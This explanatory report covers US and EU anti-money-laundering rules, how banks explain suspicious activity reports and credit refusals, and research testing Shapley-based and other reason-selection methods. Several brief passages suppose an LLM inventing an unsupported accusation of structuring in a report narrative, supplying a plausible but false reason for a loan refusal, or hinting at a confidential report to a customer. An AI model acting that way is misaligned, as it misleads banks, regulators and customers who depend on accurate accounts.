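The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) requires US banks to run anti-money-laundering (AML) programs and to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act. In a SAR, a bank explains to the authorities why it suspects a customer of laundering money. It must not tell the customer that the report exists, whereas a refused borrower can ask the bank for its reasons.

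### From an alert to a report

Suppose the woman who applied for the car loan deposited cash on five consecutive Mondays: $2,100, $2,450, $1,900, $2,600 and $2,350, or $11,400 in all. For the previous two years, her account had received only her salary. The bank's monitoring system raises an alert when a customer who rarely uses cash makes cash deposits totaling more than $10,000 within 30 days, so the fifth deposit triggers one.

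An analyst looks at the alert and either closes it or passes it to an investigator, who goes through the customer's account history and may ask her about the money. The bank then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. Under the filing instructions that FinCEN (2026) updated in April, a bank must report transactions totaling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading Bank Secrecy Act requirements, or that she is using the bank to commit a crime. It must also report transactions that are out of character for the customer or have no apparent lawful purpose, if it has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. The bank normally has 30 days to file after first detecting facts that might justify a report, or up to 60 if it has no suspect.

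Her deposits are large enough and unusual for her, so the decision depends on whether they have a reasonable explanation. If the investigator learns that she opened a weekend market stall this spring and that the amounts fit its takings, the bank does not need to file.

Along the way, the bank may have to explain three things:

| What needs explaining | Who is likely to ask | What the answer draws on | What US rules require |
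|---|---|---|---|
| Why the monitoring system has its current settings | Examiners and the bank's independent testers | The bank's risk assessment and tests of the thresholds | A reasonably designed, risk-based program |
| Why the bank raised or closed an alert | Investigators, testers and examiners | The rule or score behind the alert, and the analyst's findings | No written reason for a decision not to file |
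| Why the facts are suspicious | Law enforcement | Transactions, customer records and the customer's own account | A clear, complete and concise narrative |

The statement "Her cash deposits passed $10,000" fully explains the alert, but it does not show that $10,000 is a sensible threshold or give any reason to think the customer broke the law.

### What the narrative must contain

The narrative is the free-text part of a SAR. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2019), it should explain who is conducting the activity, what instruments they are using, when and where it happened, why the filer finds it suspicious, and how it was done. FinCEN's instructions call for a description that covers "what was unusual or irregular that caused suspicion", in chronological order where that helps.

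If the investigator had found no real stall, the core of a good narrative might read: "Between March 2 and March 30, the customer made five cash deposits totaling $11,400 at the Elm Street branch. For the previous two years, her account had received only salary payments. On April 3 she told a branch employee that the cash came from a weekend market stall, but the market she named had closed in January."

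The last sentence is included because FinCEN wants banks to describe any explanation the customer gave, including when and to whom. The narrative doesn't mention the monitoring system because FinCEN tells banks to describe their own policies and practices only where a reader needs them to understand the activity, and a police officer can follow this case without knowing about the 30-day rule.

Some of the other instructions concern form. A bank must not put tables or legal disclaimers in the narrative, though chatbots often include both. It can attach transaction data as a separate file of up to one megabyte, and it keeps the supporting documents for five years rather than sending them. When it reports continuing activity, it must not copy an entire earlier narrative into the new one.

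Human writers often fail to meet this standard. According to the examination manual of the FFIEC, the council through which US banking agencies coordinate their examinations, some banks file narratives so incomplete, incorrect or disorganized that further analysis is difficult or impossible.

The bank is responsible for the narrative's accuracy, whoever or whatever drafted it. The form lists a contact office for investigators rather than an author. But the customer cannot hold the bank to account as a borrower who was refused credit can. Federal law protects the bank and its employees from civil liability to her for making the report, and because she never sees it, she cannot point out that the bank has confused her with someone else. The bank, or an investigator who checks the facts independently, has to catch any error.

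### An account of evidence

A SAR narrative has to match the bank's records rather than a model's computation, so a checker can compare every date and amount in the draft with the transaction file without knowing how the monitoring software works. The source material is already in writing, and the drafter's task is to select from it and put it in order. For these reasons, SAR narratives are the most natural use of LLM drafting in a bank.

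A draft's choice of facts is harder to check than its dates. Comparing amounts would not reveal that the draft had left out a customer's genuine market stall, so the checker also has to search the file for facts that favor the customer.

The "why" causes a different problem, because an LLM might add that the customer deposited the money in small amounts "in an apparent attempt to avoid reporting requirements". Banks must separately report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting up a sum to avoid that report, known as structuring, is a crime. In joint answers to frequently asked questions, FinCEN (2025) and the banking agencies explained that a series of transactions at or near $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR. The bank also needs some reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the rule. Weekly deposits of about $2,000 are even weaker evidence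 of structuring. A bank that filed the LLM's narrative would be accusing the woman of a crime on the basis of a phrase that probably appears in a great many SARs.

Whose reasons the narrative reports also depends on the order of work. If an investigator concludes that the deposits are suspicious and then asks for a draft, the narrative reports the investigator's reasons. But if an LLM reads the file first and writes a persuasive case for filing, which the investigator approves in two minutes, the conclusion came from the LLM. The narrative is then the LLM's self-explanation as well as an account of the evidence, and nobody can be sure that the facts it cites are the ones that led the LLM to recommend filing.

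### The 2021 statement on monitoring models

Explaining the monitoring system is closer to ordinary model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (April 2021) described how the banking agencies' guidance on models applied to AML. The agencies let each bank decide whether its system counted as a model, and thought that a simple tool flagging transactions above a set value probably did not. Whatever a bank called its system, they considered it prudent to test periodically whether the filtering criteria and thresholds still worked, and to have someone independent validate the method.

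The agencies also recognized that these models are unusual in two ways. Banks usually want them to catch as much suspicious activity as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Banks also often cannot compare predictions with outcomes, because they lack information about what came of their reports. A bank may never learn whether a customer it reported was a criminal, whereas a lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted.

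The second point makes explanation more important, because a validator who cannot score the system's answers has to rely more on how it reached them. If the system marks customers as risky because they send money abroad on Fridays, someone should be able to see that and question whether it makes sense.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies withdrew the statement on April 17, 2026, when they issued SR 26-2, which has no separate discussion of AML. A machine-learning system that scores accounts for suspicion would still count as a model under the new guidance, and probably a fairly important one, because it helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement. A fixed rule like the one that flagged the woman's deposits probably would not count. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it does not cover an LLM that reviews alerts.

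The legal duty behind the statement still applies. Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* noted when the statement was new that the law requires AML systems to be reasonably designed and risk-based, so a regulator could easily find an untested monitoring system inadequate, whatever the status of the guidance. A bank that stopped testing its thresholds in April 2026 would be taking a considerable risk.

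### FinCEN's support for AI

Ten days before the withdrawal, FinCEN proposed an overhaul of the rules for AML programs. In *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), the bureau wrote that it shared industry concerns that model risk guidance might be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted" to illicit finance. It added that it had never been party to such guidance, although the banking agencies had consulted it on the 2021 statement.

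FinCEN encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI but would not require any particular technology. It says banks that experiment responsibly will not face a greater risk of enforcement solely for using new tools. When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank's use of AI had produced "demonstrable outputs" showing that its program was effective. A bank could therefore get credit for an AI system that finds criminals, and FinCEN does not make that credit depend on whether the bank can explain how the system finds them.

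The proposal would also change how a bank defends its settings. Once a bank has properly established a program, only a significant or systemic failure to carry it out would justify major action. One of FinCEN's examples of a failure is a monitoring system that misses material volumes or types of transactions. Examiners and auditors would assess whether the bank's decisions follow from a reasonably designed risk assessment, and should not substitute their own subjective judgment for the bank's. An examiner would have a weak case against a $10,000 threshold if they merely preferred $8,000, but a much stronger one if the bank's own assessment called cash businesses high-risk and its system ignored their deposits.

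This seems a sensible test of tuning that a bank can meet without interpreting every alert. But a bank can write a risk assessment to fit the system it already has. FinCEN warns against "paper programs", but an examiner who must defer to the bank's judgment may have trouble telling a paper program from a real one.

FinCEN took comments on its proposal until June 9. The Federal Reserve did not join the other banking agencies in issuing matching proposals in April but published its own in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In late October, the *Quarterly* still described the rules as proposals.

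### Alerts that the bank closes

A bank does not have to record why it decided against filing a SAR. FinCEN had encouraged such records since 2006, and in the October 2025 answers it clarified that it had never required them. For banks that keep them, a short statement is usually enough, with more detail for complex investigations. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes Treasury Under Secretary Hurley acknowledging complaints about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" for these decisions.

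When FinCEN updated its filing instructions in April 2026, it repeated that cash transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. It added that "appropriate records must be maintained in each case" but did not specify which records. A cautious bank would probably keep a written record of a sentence or two.

Requiring less paperwork is easy to defend when an analyst closes an alert after finding an innocent explanation, such as the market stall, because a long explanation would help nobody. It is harder to defend when software closes thousands of alerts. An investigator who receives a wrongly filed SAR may notice the mistake, but normally nobody sees a wrongly closed alert. If the bank also keeps no record of why alerts were closed, its testers have to reopen a sample of cases and investigate them from scratch.

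Missing reasons can also make the next system worse. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international AML standards, examined new technology in a 2021 report. According to Télécom Paris' *More AI, Less Box Ticking*, one concern in the report was that machine learning would train on a bank's past reports, including false positives and other errors, and repeat them. The same would apply to alerts that tired analysts closed too quickly. Recorded reasons give developers some chance of telling careful decisions from careless ones.

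LLMs weaken the argument that writing a closing note for every alert costs too much, because they can write each one in seconds. The value of a note depends on the information the LLM was given. A tester can check a note that cites the stall's registration and compares the deposits with its takings. A generic statement such as "Activity appears consistent with the customer's profile" could appear in any file and gives the tester nothing specific to check.

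### International standards

FATF's handout *Opportunities and Challenges of New Technologies for AML/CFT* names machine learning as offering the greatest advantage, partly because it can reduce manual work and false positives in monitoring. According to Télécom Paris's summary, FATF worries that without explainability it is hard to assess how accurately a black-box model identifies suspicious transactions. FATF also found it difficult to define an acceptable level of machine error. Both are concerns an examiner would have about whether a system works, and neither addresses why it flagged a particular customer.

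The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, published principles for AI in financial crime compliance in 2022. They cover legitimate purpose, proportionate use, design and technical expertise, accountability and oversight, and openness and transparency. The last principle warns that openness should not breach the confidentiality of reports or help criminals evade detection. With a detailed public explanation of the 30-day rule, for example, a launderer would know to deposit only $9,900 a month.

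In September 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked banks to study the feasibility of using AI to monitor suspicious activity and to draw up plans for adopting it.

EU AML law gives customers the right to obtain an explanation of decisions that banks make using automated processes or AI, and to challenge those decisions, except in relation to a report of suspicion to the authorities. Article 76 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, which applies from July 2027, allows banks to base such decisions on the customer information that AML law requires them to collect. It requires meaningful human intervention in any decision to refuse or end a customer relationship, or to change how closely the bank checks a customer.

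The provision therefore protects customers by requiring a human in decisions that directly affect them. It does not list closing an alert among those decisions, so a European bank could automate that step without breaching the provision, though it would still have to show that its monitoring works.

### Giving reasons without revealing a report

US law forbids a bank to disclose a suspicious activity report, or any information that would reveal one exists, to the person it concerns. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) explains that the ban exists because disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file.

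In their September 2 statement, the agencies explain that the secrecy of a suspicious activity report (SAR) covers the report but not the underlying facts, transactions and documents. Many banks had wrongly concluded that it was safest to tell a suspected customer as little as possible. A bank may discuss dates and amounts with the customer, ask where her money came from, or tell her that it is closing her account because of suspected fraud. A well-informed customer may guess from this that the bank has filed a SAR, but sharing the facts alone does not count as revealing the filing. Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that banks can probably say more than some had thought they could.

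The agencies did not discuss credit refusals, where a bank has less freedom to stay silent because Regulation B entitles the applicant to specific and accurate reasons. Suppose the bank refuses the woman's loan because it cannot establish where the $11,400 came from. It can tell her, "We could not verify the source of recent cash deposits." This reason is accurate and describes the underlying facts, and it would be true whether or not the bank had filed a suspicious activity report. The secrecy rule does not require the bank to give a false reason such as "insufficient income", which would breach Regulation B.

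The two laws do conflict if the bank's policy is to refuse anyone on whom it has filed a SAR. The accurate reason for the refusal would be the SAR, which the bank cannot disclose, and any other reason would be inaccurate. The bank can avoid this by having the loan officer or scorecard consider the deposits without any information about whether a SAR exists. It can then state its actual reasons in full.

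The same separation is the best protection when an LLM writes to customers. In the original example, the scorecard based the woman's refusal on her card use and payment record, not her cash deposits. An LLM with access to her entire file could still mention "a pending review of your account activity", which would give her a false reason for the refusal and might also reveal the SAR. Instructing the LLM to keep SARs secret offers some protection, but it cannot reveal SAR information that it never receives.

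A bank that lets customers question a chatbot also has to plan for a customer asking, "Have you reported me?" The chatbot needs to give everyone the same answer, for example, that the bank never discusses whether it has filed a suspicious activity report. If it reassured customers who had no report filed on them and declined to answer the others, its refusal would reveal that the bank had filed one.

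## What examinations, enforcement cases and surveys show

Bank examiners' findings about individual firms are confidential, so outsiders rarely learn how well lenders follow the rules. One exception is the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025), which describes examinations of lenders that used credit scoring models, including machine-learning models. The report does not name the lenders and always refers to "institutions" in the plural, so any one finding may concern a single company.

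### Reasons that auto lenders had not checked

CFPB examiners looked at how car lenders chose the reasons in their adverse-action notices. Some of the lenders' models used more than a thousand input variables. The examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, and had not validated that their method of choosing reasons gave accurate results.

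The CFPB criticized the lenders for not checking whether the reasons they gave applicants were accurate. It did not report that any applicant had received a false reason, and a lender that has not checked may still happen to send accurate letters.

A lender can get the reasons wrong in many ways when its model has a thousand variables. Suppose the woman's lender has 30 variables about her credit cards, each of which takes one point off her score, and a single variable for missed payments that takes off 15. If the software ranks variables one at a time, missed payments come first, and her cards may not appear in the letter, although together they take off twice as many points. If the software adds up related variables before ranking them, card use comes first. Someone has to choose between these methods and then check that the software follows the one they chose. Testing how well the model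 predicts defaults won't show whether the reasons are right, because the model can predict very well while the letters give the wrong reasons.

The CFPB accepted that lenders may use post-hoc explanation methods to find their reasons, provided they can validate the accuracy of those methods. Its examiners told the lenders to test and validate any method they used. The CFPB's account does not specify a test or an acceptable error rate. The lenders revised their policies and sent in reports on their validation, which the examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published its account.

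In separate examinations of credit card lenders, the examiners themselves used open-source software to build alternatives to the lenders' models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that seemed able to meaningfully reduce racial disparities while predicting about as well. The CFPB does not describe examiners testing the auto lenders' stated reasons in a similar way, such as by recomputing them for a few hundred refused applicants. Examiners who can build alternative models could presumably do that too.

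The search for less discriminatory models relied heavily on the effects test, which is no longer in Regulation B. The duty behind the criticism of the notices remains, but the CFPB is enforcing less and is now less likely to raise the problem with a lender that has never validated the reasons it gives.

The examiners also found that auto lenders kept a variable if their analysis showed any purported contribution to accuracy, without assessing the size of the contribution or documenting a business reason for using the variable. Any such variable can appear as a principal reason in a letter to an applicant, and the lender's staff may be unable to explain why it matters if the applicant asks.

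### The Earnest settlement

A Massachusetts case shows more clearly how wrong reasons get into letters. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a private student loan company (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The details below are allegations from the settlement itself, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, and Earnest denies them.

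When Earnest's employees declined an application manually, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked numerous reasons, including ones based on educational variables that Earnest's models scored, such as school rank, degree type, and the Cohort Default Rate (the average rate of loan defaults associated with a college). If the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee picked another one, so an applicant who lost points because of her college could have received a letter that gave a different reason.

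Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason for a denial by the underwriting model, an employee had to determine the reason "without insight as to why the model declined the application" and could offer only a plausible one.

A bank could easily give that job to an LLM, which would make the problem harder to notice. An employee who doesn't know why a model refused someone may tell a manager, but an LLM given the application will usually find a plausible reason, perhaps a short credit history, and write it up fluently.

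The attorney general alleged that the wrong reasons violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and therefore also the state's consumer protection law. The $2.5 million also settled allegations about racial disparities, automatic refusals of applicants without a green card, and a lack of fair-lending tests, so it can't be read as the penalty for wrong reasons alone. No court ruled on the allegations.

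The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office required Earnest to adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for underwriting, though the settlement's list of definitions does not include "interpretable". Earnest must also be able to validate the accuracy of each reason on every notice. This is stricter than what the CFPB's examiners asked of the auto lenders, who had to validate their methods. A lender whose LLM writes 99 accurate letters out of every 100 might reasonably conclude that its method works, but under the Massachusetts terms it would also need a way to check the reasons in every letter.

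The settlement also requires Earnest to keep the records needed to check old refusal letters. It must keep an inventory of its underwriting models, with each model's parameters and dates of use, as well as each applicant's inputs and the model's prediction. A tester could use these records to rerun a refusal from two years ago, change one input, and see whether the stated reason was accurate. A lender that let a vendor's LLM make the decision usually could not do this, because it would not have the parameters and the vendor might have retired that version.

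The Massachusetts authorities and the CFPB's examiners both found the problem by looking at lenders' internal processes. An applicant would have had little chance of finding it, because a letter that cites her income looks the same whether or not income was the reason. Complaints probably reveal few such errors, so a shortage of public cases would be weak evidence that the reasons lenders give are accurate.

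Neither episode was about prose written by an LLM. The CFPB criticized how lenders selected reasons, and the settlement does not describe Earnest's reason generator as a language model. A lender that uses an LLM to write notices can learn from both, but neither shows how an authority would treat a letter that lists the right factors and then invents a cause for one of them.

### What examiners asked about in 2026

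According to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which summarizes a June Reuters report, US supervisors at the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks in routine examinations about controls, client data, governance, vendors and subcontractors, and plans for when AI fails. They particularly wanted to know whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its authorized limits, and whether the bank could shut it down.

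By October, three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

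These questions deal with security and control, and none is about explaining an output. That focus is understandable in a year when regulators were worried about cyberattacks and rogue agents. But a bank could answer every question well and still send inaccurate refusal letters, and being able to switch a system off does little for applicants who have already received one.

These two reports do not establish that examiners ignore explanations. Both relied on unnamed sources, who may have passed on the more dramatic questions and left out the routine ones. The June questions were reportedly meant only to improve regulators' understanding of how banks use AI, so they are not a list of requirements. Both reports also predate the OCC's November framework, in which explainability is one factor in rating how risky a use is.

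British supervisors have raised the subject more openly. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the PRA's sessions with chief risk officers in late 2025 covered explainability along with risk appetite, data quality and monitoring, and that the PRA planned to repeat them in 2026. The sessions were group discussions, in which a bank has less to fear than in an examination but also less reason to disclose its failures.

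The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat their customers, has used its supervisory work more directly. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from that work. The aim is to help firms apply the existing rules to AI, according to a law firm's summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports a warning from some lawyers that the FCA has detected failings at more than 200 firms and may respond with tougher supervision and enforcement. The tougher response is a prediction, and "failings in the use of AI" could include many problems other than poor explanations.

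### How well firms understand the AI they use

Surveys cover many more firms than published cases do, but they rely on firms' own assessments. In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of British financial firms, only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly understood it, according to Insurance Business' *Generative AI poses governance dilemma for financial services, new report warns*.

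The two regulators published a new edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on October 26, 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey. Of the responding firms, 86% used AI, and generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. The table's figures on knowledge and vendors come from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), and its last two rows come from DIGIT.

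| What firms reported in 2026 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Deep knowledge of AI they developed themselves | 77% |
| Deep knowledge of third-party AI | 24% |
| Reliance on vendors' assurances and contracts for third-party AI | 81% |
| Difficulty applying model risk management principles to vendors' models | 54% |
| Limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI | 34% |
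| Firmwide AI policies, principles or standards | 94% |
| Ongoing monitoring of AI systems | About half |

The 2024 and 2026 figures on understanding do not form a trend, because the 2024 figures cover AI in general and the 2026 figures separate in-house from third-party systems. The 2026 figures suggest that the problem is with third-party systems, since most firms think they understand their own systems well but few think that about the ones they buy.

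Third parties also supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024, although the regulators warned that differences in who responded limit such comparisons. A contract may entitle a bank to compensation when a vendor's system fails, but it doesn't explain why the system refused a particular applicant. A vendor's assurance might do so if it included test results for the stated reasons, rather than just a general promise that the product is "explainable".

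Almost every firm had something in writing about AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and only around half reported periodic reviews. This gap between policies and monitoring resembles what the CFPB found at the auto lenders.

These figures may well be too favourable. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) noted, while the survey was still open, that participation was voluntary. Firms with weak oversight of their AI had little reason to take part. Firms also judged for themselves whether they had "deep knowledge", and some may have overrated it.

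### Where LLMs already write to customers

The British survey also gives a rough idea of how many firms let AI write to their customers. DIGIT reports that, among firms that completed the full survey, 16% (about 17 firms) used AI agents for automated customer communications, and 34% (about 36 firms) either did so or planned to. At most 9% let agents approve customer outcomes or planned to in the coming year.

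So more firms are willing to let an agent write to a customer than to let it decide her case. This is consistent with a scorecard refusing the car loan and an LLM writing the letter, but it does not show that any firm does this. "Customer communications" could mean appointment reminders, answers about opening hours or refusal letters, and an error in a refusal letter is far more serious than an error in the other two.

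There is less evidence on suspicious activity reports. The FSOC roundtable showed that the industry is interested in using AI for them, but not how many banks are doing so. Even FinCEN would have difficulty counting LLM-drafted narratives, because once an investigator has approved them, they look like any others.

A bank's own records would be more useful, particularly the share of LLM drafts that its investigators corrected before filing and what they corrected. Vendors tend to advertise the hours their software saves, which is a poor substitute because investigators save the most time when they approve every draft without reading it.

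## Tests of the feature attributions behind stated reasons

If the software that computes a lender's reasons picks the wrong factors, the refusal letter will be wrong even when an LLM copies those reasons perfectly, and it will probably read better than a bare list would. An LLM that never sees the scoring model cannot notice the error, so its narrative could be more accurate than the attributions behind it only by luck. The CFPB's examiners told auto lenders to validate the method behind their reasons but did not name a test. Researchers have tried several, and the result depends a good deal on which one a lender picks.

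### From a score to a list of reasons

Three years before those examinations became public, Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2022) described a procedure in unusual detail in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that an applicant will default. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

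The bank first groups related inputs into factors that it can name to an applicant. It then chooses the profile of someone it would approve as a reference, and divides the difference between the applicant's log-odds and the reference's log-odds among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

For the division, the procedure uses a formula that Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game, and on which SHAP also rests. The contribution of factor k is:

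φₖ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here K is the number of factors, and S runs through every set of factors that leaves out k. The term v(S) is the log-odds of a mixed profile, with the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference's values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in log-odds when factor k also switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before k does. The contributions add up to the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference.

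Grouping can change the reasons. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated credit card customers and refused anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeded 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 85.8%. When they treated each input separately, the two largest contributions were accounts at least 30 days past due (31.3%) and the total amount past due (28.9%), with the age of her credit history third at 26.5%. A notice with two reasons would have mentioned late payments twice. When they combined the measures of late payment, that group took 75.7% and credit age came second with 30.2%. (The shares exceed 100% because her balances counted slightly in her favor.)

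Another reason to group inputs that nearly always move together is that switching only one of them creates a profile unlike any real customer's, and a model's output for such a profile is unreliable.

### When two factors act together

Shanklin and colleagues test the procedure with a small example. A short credit history and high card utilization together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the applicant's other features.

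Switching credit history to the applicant's value raises the log-odds by 4 if utilization has already been switched, and otherwise has no effect. With four factors, the sets of other factors that contain utilization are utilization alone, utilization with delinquency, utilization with inquiries, and all three. The formula gives them weights of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which total 1/2. Credit history therefore contributes half of 4, or 2, and the same calculation gives 2 for utilization.

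| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries, although fixing either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If she is 3.5 above the bank's limit, lowering her utilization alone would get her approved, but clearing up the delinquency alone would not. If the utilization figure is a credit bureau's mistake, nothing in the notice would lead her to check it.

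Ranking factors by the last column instead could leave the largest penalty in her file out of the letter, because that column shows the effect of changing only one factor at a time. Suppose that either a short history or high utilization is enough to trigger the whole penalty of 4. Fixing one of them then changes nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty, so both factors would get zero.

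Shapley's formula handles this second case better, since it again gives each factor 2. But the applicant can fix either factor in the first case and has to fix both in the second. An LLM that receives only the contributions cannot tell the two cases apart, so anything it writes about what would help her is a guess.

A notice with four reasons would name every factor in this example, but few real models have only four. The bank could also treat history and utilization as one group, which would then lead the list with 4. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule to replace Shapley's. They accept that splitting a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but find nothing in Regulation B to show that the size of a factor's share should decide whether a notice mentions it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) makes the related point that neither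 the statutes nor the regulation defines a principal reason well, so several methods can meet the requirement.

### Who the applicant is compared with

The choice of reference changed the leading reason in the car loan scorecard. More complex models have the same problem, and many more references are possible.

Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly choose a reference with the best or nearly the best values on every input. In their example, the reference is at the 75th percentile of each input and has a 1.6% probability of default, although the bank would accept applicants with a probability of up to 25%. A notice that compares an applicant with such a strong profile mostly explains why the applicant is not an excellent customer. Shanklin and colleagues want a reference near the approval threshold, which the procedure permits.

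That advice rules out the worst choices but does not determine which of the others to use, as a simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows. (Sudjianto was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers.) Sudjianto and Burakov generated artificial credit records, trained a model made of many small decision trees, and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then explained 400 refusals in each of five runs, comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. In one version they drew the 50 at random from that group, and in the other they took the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant.

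The leading reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants, even though both versions used people close to the approval line and both would fit the first example method in the CFPB's commentary fairly well. Errors in the model had much less effect. Because the data were artificial, the researchers knew each applicant's true risk, and replacing the model's estimates with the true values changed the leading reason for only 7% of applicants.

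One applicant had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of her card limits. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had any late payments, so delinquency contributed 1.87 to her log-odds and card borrowing slightly helped her. Everyone in the similar group had a late payment, and they used only 27% of their limits, so compared with that group, card borrowing contributed 1.14 and delinquency 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because it had the largest change of its kind, so most applicants would see a smaller one.

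In the same case, her second-largest adverse factor relative to the random group was the age of her credit file, although her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had designed their simulated data so that a young file lowers the risk of someone who borrows heavily on cards. The reason was therefore correct for that model, but "age of credit file" would confuse her. An LLM asked to make it clearer might well write, wrongly, that her credit history was too short.

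I do not expect lenders to agree on one reference, and they may not need to. A lender should at least fix and record its choice before it sees the results. Otherwise it could try several references and keep the one that produces the most convenient reasons.

### Measures that pick different winners

A lender that wants to validate its reasons also has to choose a measure of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four inputs that gives a score of 20 in the case being explained, then graded three explanations of that score. Each explanation assigns a number to every input and names the two inputs with the highest numbers.

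| Inputs named | Error in predicting the effect of single changes (lower is better) | Score lost when only the named inputs remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the named inputs are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different explanation highest. The first explanation perfectly predicts what happens when any one input changes, and removing input 1 alone lowers the score by 12 of the 20 points. But inputs 1 and 2 by themselves produce a score of only 1, because most of their effect depends on the other two inputs.

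This proves that the measures can conflict, but not that they often do. A vendor that tested its product on all three could still advertise whichever result looked best.

### Tests of commercial tools

The largest public test of explanation tools for lending is now more than three years old. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) ran it with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, using real credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, and reported it in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They selected 3,000 credit card applicants whom a model would have refused, then used nine tools, five from companies and four open-source, to identify four factors behind each refusal.

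Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused applicant on the four named factors. If the model accepted many of them, something other than the four factors must have mattered. In the second, they improved the refused applicant's values for those factors and checked whether the model then accepted the applicant. They ran both tests on complex models, some with hundreds of inputs, and on a simple logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does.

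| How the tool chose four factors | Complex models: lookalikes accepted (lower is better) | Complex models: accepted after changes (higher is better) | Simple model: lookalikes accepted (lower is better) | Simple model: accepted after changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest SHAP values that raised the risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

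On the complex models, SHAP did far better than LIME, which was not much better than picking factors at random. On the simple model, SHAP did better on the lookalike test, but LIME did better on the change test. Shanklin and colleagues constructed this kind of reversal, and here it appears with real credit records, although each average covers only three or four tools.

A small choice in how the tools used SHAP also affected the results. Some ranked factors by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign, so they could name a factor that had helped the applicant. On complex models, 24% of lookalikes were accepted with the worst of these tools, compared with 6% with the worst tool that counted only factors that hurt the applicant.

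Blattner and colleagues could compare the tools only with one another and with chance. Their data provider also hid the names of some inputs, so the researchers could not test the last step, in which a lender turns inputs into the reasons an applicant reads. Sudjianto and Burakov partly addressed the first limitation by simulating records for which they knew the true risks, but artificial records may be tidier than real ones.

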